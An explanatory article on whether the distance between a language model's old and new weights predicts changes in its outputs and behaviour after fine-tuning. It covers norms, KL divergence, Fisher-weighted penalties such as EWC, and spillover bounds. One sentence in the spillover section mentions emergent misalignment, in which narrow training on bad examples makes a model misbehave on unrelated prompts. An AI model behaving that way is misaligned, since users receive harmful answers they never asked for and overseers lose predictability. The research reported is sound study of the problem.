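# Whether weight-space distance predicts if a fine-tuned language model keeps its behaviour

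## How change in weights, outputs and behaviour is measured

Weight-space distance is a single number that measures how far a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, have moved from one version to the next. A developer trains a language model on a large body of text, releases it, and then trains it further to add knowledge, correct a fault or improve its mathematics. Each round of training moves the weights and may also change answers that nobody intended to change.

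A team that has retrained a deployed model can compute the distance between the old and new weights in minutes. Finding out how the model's behaviour has changed is much harder, because users may ask it anything. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), a study of what models forget during further training, describes measuring the shift on all of a model's earlier tasks as infeasible, since nobody can list them. Whether weight distance can stand in for behavioural tests depends on which distance the team computes, which behaviour it cares about and what it wants to use the prediction for.

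### Models and the ways of retraining them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. To produce text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The program can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The model's weights, of which a large model has billions, determine the distribution it computes from the text so far. The symbol θ stands for all the weights together, and Δθ stands for the change in them from an update, which means any step from one version of a model to the next.

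Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with answers from an outside source. It raises the probability of those answers by minimising the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually uses answers that the model has produced during training. Each answer gets a reward, and training minimises the average of −A(x,y) log π(y|x), where A is the reward relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. This raises the probability of better answers and lowers that of worse ones. Training on the model's own current outputs is called on-policy, "policy" being the RL term for the model's output distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that sampling answers from the model and then imitating only the correct ones is also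 on-policy, although the imitation step looks just like SFT.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits which numbers training can change. As *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) describes it, LoRA keeps an m × n weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a scaled product BA, where B is m × r, A is r × n, and the rank r is much smaller than m or n. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. With r = 8, LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix (16.8 million weights). Adding BA can still alter all 16.8 million entries, so training few numbers does not guarantee a small Δθ.

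### Distance between two sets of weights

The L1 norm of Δθ is the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights. The L2 norm, called the Frobenius norm for a matrix, is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two weights change by 3 and 4, the L1 norm is 7 and the L2 norm is 5. The two norms can differ greatly in a large network. Changing one weight by 1 makes both norms 1, while changing 10,000 weights by 0.01 each gives an L1 norm of 100 and an L2 norm of 1. Unless another measure is named, "weight-space distance" below means the L2 norm.

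A raw L2 norm is hard to interpret without a scale, so researchers often divide it by the norm of the original weights, ‖Δθ‖/‖θ‖. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a test of methods for merging models, gives a whole-model example, though its network outputs decisions in one pass and does not write text. The released weights have a norm of 1,427.2, and the first fine-tune moved them by 6.34, or about 0.44%. That fine-tune is farther from each of the nine other checkpoints compared (6.52 to 7.46) than from the released weights. Evidently, two updates of nearly equal length can produce quite different weights. The ratio can also be calculated for each layer, as Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) do in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. This shows a large change in one layer that a whole-model figure would dilute.

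Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new weight vectors. For short updates, it gives very little information beyond the L2 norm. When Δθ is small and roughly at right angles to θ, cosine distance is about half the square of the relative distance. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2-7B on mathematics with two optimisers, Adam and Muon. An optimiser is the rule that turns the training signal into weight updates. Muon moved the weights 2.37 times as far as Adam by L2 and 5.61 times as far by cosine distance, which closely matches the square of 2.37, 5.62. Comparing the directions of two updates requires the cosine between their Δθ vectors, which is a different quantity.

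The spectral norm measures the change ΔW in a single weight matrix. It is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch an input vector, and it equals the largest singular value of ΔW. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. If ΔW has singular values 5 and 0, both norms are 5. If the values are 3.54 and 3.54, the Frobenius norm is still about 5, but the spectral norm is 3.54.

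A claim that an update was small needs to specify the norm, because two norms can rank the same updates in opposite orders. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, trained Qwen3-4B by RL on mathematics, once with Muon and once with AdamW, a close variant of Adam, each at its best learning rate. Averaged over weight matrices, the Frobenius norm of the change was 0.218 for Muon and 0.074 for AdamW, so Muon's change was about three times as large. The spectral norm was 0.0083 for Muon and 0.0174 for AdamW, which makes Muon's change about half as large by that measure.

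Some researchers count how many weights changed at all, but these counts partly reflect how computers store numbers. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, 81% of the weights in the embeddings, the part of the network that turns tokens into vectors, were identical bit for bit after fine-tuning, compared with 6 or 7% in three sampled layers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that updates in their own RL runs looked sparse because they used a 16-bit number format, in which very small changes are lost to rounding. Training in a 32-bit format gave the same performance, and the sparsity disappeared. Another measure multiplies each weight's squared change by its Fisher information, which expresses how strongly the outputs react to changes in that weight.

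### Distance between two sets of outputs

To compare outputs fairly, both versions have to read the same text. If each writes freely, they part at the first different token, and from then on they are continuing different passages. Researchers therefore use teacher forcing: they fix a text, run both versions over it, and compare the old distribution p with the new distribution q at every position. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, uses three measures, each averaged over positions. Her models changed through compression, which shrinks or thins the weights to save memory, but the definitions suit any update:

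- KL divergence: Σ p(v) ln [p(v)/q(v)], summed over all tokens v
- total variation: ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|
- flip rate: the share of positions at which the most probable token differs between p and q

KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It becomes very large if the new model gives almost no probability to a token that was likely under the old model. Total variation ranges from 0 to 1.

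KL also depends on the order of its arguments. The forward version, written above, averages under the old model, so tokens that the old model would rarely have produced count for little. The reverse version averages under the new model. Felicio chose the forward direction to measure how an update disturbs the old model's decisions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) associates SFT with forward KL and RL with reverse KL, but it measures both against the optimal policy for the new task, so these associations don't imply anything about the KL between an old and a new version of a model.

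The measures can give different results even for a question with only two possible answers, A and B. Suppose one update moves the probabilities of A and B from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.55), and another moves them from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25).

| Old → new | Total variation | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) → (0.45, 0.55) | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.046 | changes from A to B |
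| (0.9, 0.1) → (0.75, 0.25) | 0.15 | 0.072 | 0.092 | stays A |

The forward KL in the first case is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.55) = 0.1726 − 0.1274, or about 0.045. Total variation is equal in the two cases because 0.15 of probability moves from A to B in both. KL is larger in the second case because B grows by a factor of 2.5, from 0.1 to 0.25. Moving 0.15 from A to B shifts the gap between them by 0.3, which is enough to overturn A's initial lead of 0.2 in the first case but not its lead of 0.8 in the second. The greedy answer therefore changes only under the update with the smaller KL. Under sampling, A becomes 15 percentage points less frequent in both cases. The right measure for a team therefore depends partly on how its product picks tokens.

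On real text, two tokens tying exactly for first place can distort the flip rate. These ties can occur when models compute their scores in a 16-bit format, as they often do. Felicio found them in 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy steps, with a median of 1.16%, and they account for most of the flips when the change to the model is tiny. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) uses a softer measure, one minus the overlap between the 25 tokens that each version ranks highest, and reports it alongside KL. This measure can be zero even when the probabilities within the 25 have changed.

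### Changes in behaviour

The output measures treat every token alike, but most users care about whole answers. A changed token may lead to a solution that is worded differently but reaches the same result, or to a wrong one.

The commonest behavioural measure is benchmark loss, the drop in score on a fixed test of something the model could already do. If training on something new caused the drop, the usual term is catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used six benchmarks for their language models, covering common sense, factual accuracy, exam questions, instruction following and code, as proxies for earlier skills in general. An ability that none of the six touches could vanish without moving the average. ("Loss" has a second meaning in this literature, the model's prediction error on held-out text. Zhao and colleagues report changes in both, and the two need not agree.)

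An average score can also hide changes in individual answers, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. A negative flip is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from the Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 update. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 answered blue whale, which the benchmark counts as correct, and Qwen3 answered howler monkey. The paper defines the negative flip rate as the share of previously correct answers that become wrong.

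Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Lee and colleagues copied eight layers of a reasoning model into a medical one and tested the result on 1,273 medical questions. Accuracy stayed the same because 134 answers went from wrong to right and 134 from right to wrong, a loss of 14.4% of the 929 answers the medical model previously had right. Some of those 268 changes are probably noise, because the researchers sampled one answer per question and a model's answer can vary between samples. Sheng and Lu used greedy decoding, which removes that source of variation.

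Persona, the stable character, tone and attitudes that a model shows across conversations, is harder to score because there is no answer key. Researchers typically put a fixed set of questions to both versions of the model, rate the replies for a trait such as warmth or flattery, and report the change in the average rating as the shift in persona score. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) measures beliefs in a similar way, using an inventory of test items and reporting shifts in points. In one experiment, the researchers added a direction associated with a belief to the internal activations of three models, and the largest shifts were 13.9, 5.8 and 7.5 points. These scores depend on the items and the scale, so five-point shifts on two different inventories are not comparable.

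### Four meanings of "predict"

Even with the measures settled, people who ask whether distance predicts behaviour may be asking for quite different things.

Qu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error caused by a weight change in a toy model, a single matrix that maps an input x to the correct output. After a change Δ, the error on the old task is ½‖Δx‖², which cannot exceed ½‖Δ‖²‖x‖², where ‖Δ‖ is the spectral norm. A small change can therefore do only a little damage, while a large change may do a lot of damage or none, because Δ may send x to zero.

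Researchers may instead want a correlation across many training runs. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and used R² to assess how closely forgetting followed each candidate measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for. Spearman correlation, which is also common, compares only rank orders and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). Lee and colleagues found a median Spearman correlation of −0.014 between how far each layer's weights had moved and how far its internal representations had shifted. Even a strong correlation across one set of runs may not hold for updates made by another method.

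A team choosing among candidate updates only needs a measure that ranks them correctly, even if it gets the amount of change wrong. Felicio tested this on pairs of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The two members of each pair came from different models and texts. KL gave the lower value to the model with more flips in 11% of cases, and total variation did so in 1%.

The most demanding task is to predict whether a particular question will be a negative flip, meaning that the model answered it correctly before the update but answers it wrongly afterwards. Sheng and Lu score such predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen negative flip receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Weight-space distance has one value for the whole update, so on its own it gives every question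 the same score and cannot do better than 0.5, though it could at most predict how many answers will become wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much they can infer from the weights about change in the other three senses. Some think the size of Δθ is enough, at least when it is small. Others think its direction matters more than its size. A third group thinks it is necessary to run both versions and compare their outputs.

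## The view that small weight changes keep behaviour the same

The argument for judging an update by its size is that a network's output probabilities vary smoothly with its weights, so a small enough weight change Δθ can change the outputs only slightly. One can use calculus to derive a formula for the KL divergence between the old and new models, and an upper bound on that divergence that depends on Δθ only through its length.

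### From weight change to output change

For a fixed text, the model computes a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. When the weights change by Δθ, the scores change by about JΔθ. The matrix J has a row for each token and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that token's score changes with that weight. The approximation assumes that these rates stay nearly constant between the old weights and the new ones. A large update can break this assumption, because changing some weights alters how strongly the scores depend on others.

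The next step turns score changes into KL. Write u(v) for the change in the score of token v, and p(v) for its old probability. Putting softmax into the definition of forward KL gives an exact expression:

KL = ln Σ p(v) exp(u(v)) − Σ p(v) u(v)

When the score changes are small, the first term is close to the average of u under the old model plus half its variance. The two averages cancel, so the KL is about half the variance of u. Raising every score by 3, for instance, gives u zero variance and leaves every probability unchanged. No term proportional to the update remains, so halving a small update cuts the KL to about a quarter.

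The range over which this approximation is accurate depends on the model and the update, but the two-answer question shows how it starts to fail. When the probabilities move from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.55), the approximation (half the variance) gives 0.044 nats, and the true KL is 0.045. When they move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25), the approximation gives 0.054 nats, which is a quarter below the true KL of 0.072.

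Since u is about JΔθ, its variance is a quadratic expression in Δθ. Averaged over many texts, it becomes ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. A diagonal entry of F gives the effect of moving one weight alone, and the other entries describe how pairs of weights act together. The result is

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula, with a remaining error that shrinks as the cube of the update's length. F depends on the texts used to compute the average, so an F computed on encyclopedia articles does not describe the model's behaviour on legal questions.

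The last step adds no approximation. F has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ that measures how strongly the outputs change when the weights move in that direction. ΔθᵀFΔθ is the sum, over these directions, of λ times the squared distance moved. Replacing every λ with the largest, λmax, can only increase the sum, so the KL cannot exceed about ½λmax‖Δθ‖². An update reaches this limit only if it lies entirely along the most sensitive direction.

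Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence, so average total variation stays below about ½√λmax‖Δθ‖. A team that knew λmax for its users' texts could compute this bound from the length of an update without running the new model.

### Equal lengths, unequal effects

Suppose a model has two weights, with Fisher values of 10,000 and 1 and no interaction between them. One update moves only the first weight, by 0.005, which gives a KL of ½ × 10,000 × 0.000025, or 0.125 nats. Another update moves only the second weight by 0.005, which gives a KL of 0.0000125 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the first update could shift at most 25 percentage points of probability, and the second at most 0.25 percentage points.

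Both updates have a length of 0.005 and stay within the same limit of 0.125 nats, but a team cannot tell from the length alone which case it is in. To be sure of staying below 0.0000125 nats in every direction, the team would have to keep the update shorter than 0.00005, a hundredth of the current length, and might then be unable to teach the model anything.

Experiments on real models give evidence both for and against this view. Liu and colleagues worked with releases that store each weight as one of 16 codes, so that an interval of values rounds to the same code. They moved each of the 1.4 billion weights stored this way in Qwen3-1.7B by a random amount, up to a quarter of the distance to the nearer edge of its interval. Perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error, rose only from 11.34 to 11.39 on encyclopedia text. With moves of up to the full distance, it reached 12.9.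 The very small effect of the smaller moves is roughly what one would expect if small weight changes keep behaviour the same.

Random weight changes and a failed training run had very different effects under nearly the same restriction. On Qwen3-4B, random moves of up to the full distance raised perplexity by 6.1% on LAMBADA, a collection of passages from novels. Liu and colleagues also took a failed fine-tune of that model and clipped every weight back into its interval. Its perplexity on LAMBADA was then about 2.1 million, compared with 24.4 for the released model. Given the shape of the intervals, the clipped update can have been at most about three times as long as the random one, which is far too small a gap to explain the difference in perplexity.

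### Penalties on distance from the starting point

Researchers who want a network to keep its old skills have acted on this view for years. They add a penalty to the training loss that grows as the weights move away from their starting values. The plain version is (c/2)‖θ − θ*‖², where θ* is the starting point and c sets the strength. It penalises a given change equally in a weight with a Fisher value of 10,000 and a weight with a Fisher value of 1.

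Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, gave each weight its own resistance. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), first trains a network on task A, which leaves it at weights θ*_A. It then trains on task B by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (c/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on task B, and Fᵢ is the diagonal Fisher entry for weight i, computed on task A. (The paper writes λ for c.) When c equals 1, the penalty is ½ΔθᵀFΔθ with the off-diagonal entries of F set to zero, so EWC in effect penalises the network for its estimated output change on the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead derived the penalty from Bayes' rule. They treat what the network learned from task A as a prior for task B, and approximate that prior by a bell curve centred on θ*_A, narrow for weights with high Fisher values and wide for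 the rest.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels of every image in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell as soon as the second began. A plain penalty on weight distance prevented most of that loss but left the network unable to learn the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and kept the first. On sets of ten Atari games played in sequence, agents with ordinary training never learned to play more than one game at a time. EWC agents learned several, though they scored below ten separately trained networks.

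In a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and added a version with rotated images. Networks trained with EWC again forgot much less than those trained without a penalty, and learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. The networks were small image models, but restricting how far their weights moved reduced forgetting, and an intervention like this is better evidence than a correlation would be.

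Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to a language model in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, putting a Fisher-weighted penalty on the two small matrices that LoRA trains. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B on GSM-8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and measured old skills by average accuracy on three commonsense benchmarks. One batch of examples from each benchmark was enough to estimate the Fisher values. They compared this with a plain L2 penalty on the same matrices. They report results for two strengths of each penalty, one favouring retention and the other learning. The figures are means over three runs, with standard deviations.

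| Fine-tuning method | Old skills (%) | New task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no penalty | 60.9 ± 0.9 | 24.8 ± 0.7 |
| Plain L2 penalty, favouring retention | 65.7 ± 0.0 | 18.4 ± 3.6 |
| Plain L2 penalty, favouring learning | 63.3 ± 0.4 | 24.8 ± 1.4 |
| Fisher-weighted penalty, favouring retention | 64.9 ± 0.1 | 24.0 ± 1.7 |
| Fisher-weighted penalty, favouring learning | 63.5 ± 0.4 | 25.3 ± 2.3 |

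At the milder strength, the plain penalty preserves 2.4 points of old skill with no loss in mathematics, and the Fisher-weighted penalty does better by less than the spread between runs. The gap is larger when retention takes priority. Keeping old skills near 65% lowers the mathematics score by 6.4 points with the plain penalty and by 0.8 with the weighted one. Sliwa and colleagues also found that the tenth of parameters with the highest Fisher values hardly changed under their penalty, while the rest could change enough for the model to learn the task.

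The test is somewhat circular because the three benchmarks used to measure forgetting were also used to estimate the Fisher values. The researchers partly addressed this by estimating the values from one benchmark at a time, and found that WinoGrande or ARC Challenge alone was enough to reduce forgetting on all three. But all three test similar commonsense reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would protect other behaviour, such as translation or a model's tone.

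### Where models tuned on similar data end up

Another argument for weight distance is that models fine-tuned on similar data end up close together in weight space. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model used mainly for classification, on 36 English datasets with different random seeds, then clustered the resulting models by their weights alone. With 12 datasets and 20 runs on each, 98% of the models fell in the cluster for their own dataset. When the researchers grouped models by broader task (sentiment, topic, or inference between sentences), accuracy was 90%. Models still clustered by the kind of data they were trained on when the amount of data varied.

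These results show that training data affect the weights in recognisable ways. A team that has just updated a model wants instead to infer behaviour from the weights, and to compare the new model with its predecessor. Clusters don't show how much a model differs from its predecessor, since two models in the same cluster may resemble each other closely and both differ greatly from the model they started from. The clusters also depended on the measure. Gueta and colleagues used the cosine between Δθ vectors, which ignores length, and found no clear clusters when they tried Euclidean distance. They attributed this to the weights' norm growing during training for reasons unrelated to the data.

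Their other experiments did start from weights and measure behaviour. They took five models tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and sampled new models from the region between them by averaging their weights in different proportions. Every sampled model had a lower loss on MNLI than every model tuned on other data. When a sampled model was paired with one of the five MNLI models, the sampled model had the lower loss in 88% of pairings. Points inside the region evidently work well even though no training run produced them, which supports the idea that nearby weights give similar performance. But when the researchers continued along the line between two models and past either end, the loss soon rose steeply. An expansion around a point in the flat interior could easily miss this rise.

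Gueta and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with copies of the original model shifted in random directions by the average length of a fine-tuning update. The fine-tuned models had lower loss in 89.8% of pairs, so models equally far from the original did not perform equally well. Part of that gap comes from the skill that training adds, and the figure does not measure how far the random shifts moved the model from its original behaviour. All these comparisons use loss on a dataset, after fitting a new classification layer to each model, so they do not show whether individual answers stayed the same.

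### Distant weights that compute the same function

The first objection to weight distance is that very different weights can produce identical outputs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) makes this argument for networks built from rectifiers, units that pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a rectifier's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Since α can be any positive number, every such network has infinitely many equivalents with different weights.

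For example, a network with a single hidden unit computes θ₂ max(0, θ₁x), with both weights equal to 1. Multiplying one weight by 100 and dividing the other by 100 moves the weights a distance of about 99 but leaves every output unchanged. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves a network's function unchanged. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have symmetries of their own. Liu and colleagues list reorderings of the attention heads, the parallel units through which a layer draws on earlier tokens, and rescalings that a later normalisation step cancels.

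These symmetries leave the size view mostly intact, since ½λmax‖Δθ‖² is only an upper limit, but they undermine any fixed scale for "small". In the one-unit network with weights (1, 1), raising θ₂ by 0.005 changes the output by 0.5%. In the equivalent network with weights (100, 0.01), the same step changes the output by 50%, because the Fisher value for θ₂ is 10,000 times as large. A step length that is safe for one model may therefore be too large for another that computes the same function. Fisher-weighted distance avoids this problem because, when the old and new weights are rescaled in the same way, the larger Fisher values cancel the smaller changes.

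Defenders of weight distance reply that a model and its fine-tune share a starting point. Training proceeds from there in small steps, which rarely swap units or rescale whole layers. The fine-tune in *Altair-Nidhogg* moved the weights by 0.44% of their norm, far less than a general reshuffling would require. Gueta and colleagues found that their clusters depended on a common base model. They also cite earlier work in which separately trained networks could be joined by a straight low-loss path only after researchers corrected for symmetries or gave the networks the same initial weights.

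The reply is a good one for ordinary fine-tuning, but it fails if a developer deliberately rescales layers between versions. Liu and colleagues suggest doing this before a model's release to make more room for later updates. Anyone comparing weights from before and after the rescaling would have to undo it first.

### Estimating the Fisher matrix

The second objection is that F is impractically large. Both the formula and the Fisher-weighted penalties need it, and for a model with 1.7 billion weights it has about 3 × 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers usually keep only the diagonal, one number per weight, and ignore how weights act together. The resulting estimate of the KL can be too low or too high. Suppose two weights have the same effect on the outputs, so that all four entries of F are 1. Increasing both by d gives a KL of 2d², while increasing one and decreasing the other by d gives 0. The diagonal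 estimate is d² in both cases.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Breakout and then added random noise to its weights. Noise spread evenly over all weights did the most harm. Noise concentrated on weights with low values on the Fisher diagonal did less, so the diagonal carried information about which weights mattered. But noise confined to directions that the diagonal marked as having no effect did as much harm as noise concentrated on the low-value weights, so the diagonal understated how much those directions mattered.

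In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu and colleagues wanted to state before any training how far a model could drift if its weights stayed inside their intervals. They estimated the diagonal Fisher of Qwen3-1.7B from about 49,000 tokens of encyclopedia text, used the formula to predict how much random weight changes would raise prediction error, and then measured the actual rise. At an eighth of the available distance, the measured change was 15.9 times the prediction, but this figure is unreliable because two random draws at that distance differed from each other by about ten times the change itself. At the full distance, the measured change was 383 times the prediction on Qwen3-1.7B and 278 times on Qwen3-4B.

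Liu and colleagues rule out the missing off-diagonal entries as the cause here. When weights move independently at random, the contributions from pairs of weights average to zero, and results varied far too little between repeated draws to account for a factor in the hundreds. They leave two explanations open. An estimate built from squared gradients on sampled text may poorly reflect how the loss curves around a trained model. Or the update may be too large for a second-order formula to be accurate, since more than a billion tiny moves add up to a large one.

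The way the damage grew with distance hints at the cause of the gap between prediction and measurement. A quadratic law has an exponent of 2, so doubling the distance quadruples the effect. Liu and colleagues found exponents of 1.7 to 1.9 on Qwen3-4B. On Qwen3-1.7B they quote 2.43, with values from 2.39 to 3.40 depending on which distances they included, and leaving out the noisy smallest distance gives 2.49. At that rate the gap only doubles from a quarter of the distance to the whole, so most of the factor of 383 must already have been there at a quarter. A Fisher estimate that is too small throughout would produce this pattern, while higher-order terms would be expected to produce a much steeper curve. With only two random draws at each distance, the data do not settle the matter, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that they do.

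A penalty can still work if every Fisher value is too small by the same factor, because researchers tune c anyway and a larger c makes up for the error. EWC and its successors need only the relative importance of the weights to be roughly right. A forecast of KL in nats has no constant like c to correct it. Liu and colleagues intended their worst-case estimate as an upper bound, but the measured change could be up to 128 times larger. Real fine-tuning also moves weights in a coordinated way, so the off-diagonal terms that cancelled in their random test would affect the result. Shenfeld and colleagues found that Fisher weighting tracked forgetting much less closely than KL did. Liu and colleagues now treat the permitted distance as an adjustable setting, which they calibrate by running the changed model and measuring what it does.

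## The view that the direction of a weight change matters more than its size

In the Fisher formula, KL ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, two updates of the same length can differ ten-thousandfold in their effect on the outputs, depending on their direction. Researchers who think direction matters more than size add that a developer has little control over direction, because the training examples largely determine which way the weights move. If moving the weights that way also affects the answers to other questions, those answers will change too, even when the update is short.

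### Spillover from a few examples

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a version of this claim in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (2026). They hope it will help explain findings such as emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on m examples, and the model's output is a single number. For each example, one can list the rates at which the output changes with each weight. The list is a vector with one entry per weight, and it points in the direction that raises that output fastest. Awasthi and colleagues define three quantities:

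- The tangent space of the tuning examples contains every direction that one can form by adding multiples of these m vectors.
- Spillover is half the average squared change in the output over a chosen set of other inputs.
- Tangent-space overlap, κ, measures how strongly the tangent space affects those other inputs. For each direction in the space, take the root-mean-square change in the other outputs per unit of distance moved. κ is the smallest of these values. (The paper writes γ with a subscript for κ.)

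Gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights by adding multiples of the same m vectors, so the update stays in the tangent space as long as the rates change little during training.

A model with two weights and the output f(x) = θ·x shows why the length of a weight change can be misleading. To raise the output at x = (1, 0) by 1, gradient descent moves the weights along (1, 0) by a length of 1. To raise the output at x = (10, 0) by 1, it moves them in the same direction by only 0.1. The first step changes the output at (0.8, 0.6) by 0.8, and the second changes the output at (8, 6) by 0.1 × 8, which is also 0.8. These two inputs are at the same angle to the tuning examples, and the shorter step has the same effect because the second input is ten times larger. Neither step changes the output at (0, 1), which is at right angles to both tuning examples.

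The second case is the first with the inputs in different units, and a distance in suitable units would treat the two alike. A defender of the size view could point this out, but the suitable units depend on the inputs, so nobody can work them out from the weights alone.

For any linear model, a lower bound on spillover follows in a few lines. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the tuning examples, and let e be the list of changes that the developer wants in their outputs. To fit the examples exactly, the update must satisfy JΔθ = e. J cannot stretch a vector by more than its largest singular value, σmax, so the update must have a length of at least ‖e‖/σmax. The spillover is ½ΔθᵀKΔθ, where K is the average of xxᵀ over the other inputs. Since Δθ lies in the tangent space, ΔθᵀKΔθ is at least κ²‖Δθ‖². Therefore

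spillover ≥ ½κ²‖e‖²/σmax²

The paper's derivation omits the factor of ½, which does not affect the general theorem. In the first of the two cases above, κ is 0.8 and σmax is 1, and in the second κ is 8 and σmax is 10. In both cases the bound is 0.32, which exactly equals the spillover, ½ × 0.8².

K plays the same role here as the Fisher matrix did in the previous section. If the output is treated as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, K is the Fisher matrix and the spillover is the average KL divergence. In the size view, the largest eigenvalue over all directions gives an upper bound on the change. Awasthi and colleagues derive a lower bound from the smallest eigenvalue over the directions that training can take. Both bounds depend on the update's length, but the developer cannot choose that length freely, because an update shorter than ‖e‖/σmax cannot make the edit.

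The lower bound becomes less useful as the developer adds examples. Suppose the output at (0, 1) must also rise by 1. The update is then (1, 1), the output at (0.8, 0.6) changes by 1.4, and the spillover is 0.98. But the tangent space now contains the direction (0.6, −0.8), which has no effect on that input, so κ and the lower bound both fall to zero even though the spillover has roughly tripled. With a varied set of other inputs, κ would rarely be exactly zero, but enlarging the tangent space can never raise it. A small κ therefore doesn't guarantee that spillover will be small.

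### From linear to general models

In a non-linear model, the rates change as the weights move, so the update can drift out of the original tangent space. The general theorem keeps the same form, spillover ≥ c′κ²‖e‖²/σmax², with an unspecified positive constant c′. It holds under these conditions:

- Training uses gradient descent on squared error, with a small enough step size, and converges.
- The m vectors of rates are independent, so that the smallest singular value of J, σmin, is above zero.
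- Near the starting point, the rates change at a limited speed as the weights move, both on the tuning examples and on average over the other inputs.
- The edit ‖e‖ is small. The limit on it tightens as κ or σmin falls, and as the rates change faster.

The proof first shows that training ends close to the starting point, but at least ‖e‖/(2σmax) away from it. The part of the update that leaves the tangent space and the curvature of the outputs both introduce errors that could invalidate the linear argument. These errors grow with the square of ‖e‖, while the main effect on the outputs grows in proportion to ‖e‖, so the main effect is larger than these errors when the edit is small enough.

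These conditions describe few-shot fine-tuning with small weight changes, and language models normally train on log loss instead of squared error. Because c′ is unknown, a team cannot use the theorem to predict how much spillover will occur. The theorem does show that a small weight change alone cannot rule out spillover.

### Tests on small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models, two-layer networks and a small network with one attention layer. Each input was a sequence of five tokens, each a list of 80 random numbers. They drew inputs from two populations, A and B, and trained each model on 5,000 of them, labelled by a randomly initialised network. They then altered the labels of 8 to 100 examples from A, fine-tuned on those alone, and measured how much the outputs changed on 1,000 inputs from B. Each result is an average over 40 trials.

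In one experiment, the tokens in each population lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions A and B shared. With 32 tuning examples, the average squared change on B rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with all six in the linear model, and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. Tangent-space overlap, which the researchers computed from the model before fine-tuning, rose with these changes. When A and B share all six directions, they are the same population, so the edit has only generalised to more inputs of the kind it concerned. The cases with partial sharing are therefore better evidence of spillover.

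Another experiment tested whether an edit mainly affects inputs close to the tuning examples. Populations A and B both had a mean of zero, but B had up to 80 times the variance, so its inputs lay much farther from the tuning examples. The change on B grew with this distance, as the theorem predicts, because its bound for a linear model is proportional to B's variance. But a given update to a linear model also changes the output twice as much when the input is twice as large. The experiment shows that distance between inputs is a poor guide to spillover, but it does not test inputs that differ in kind as well as in size.

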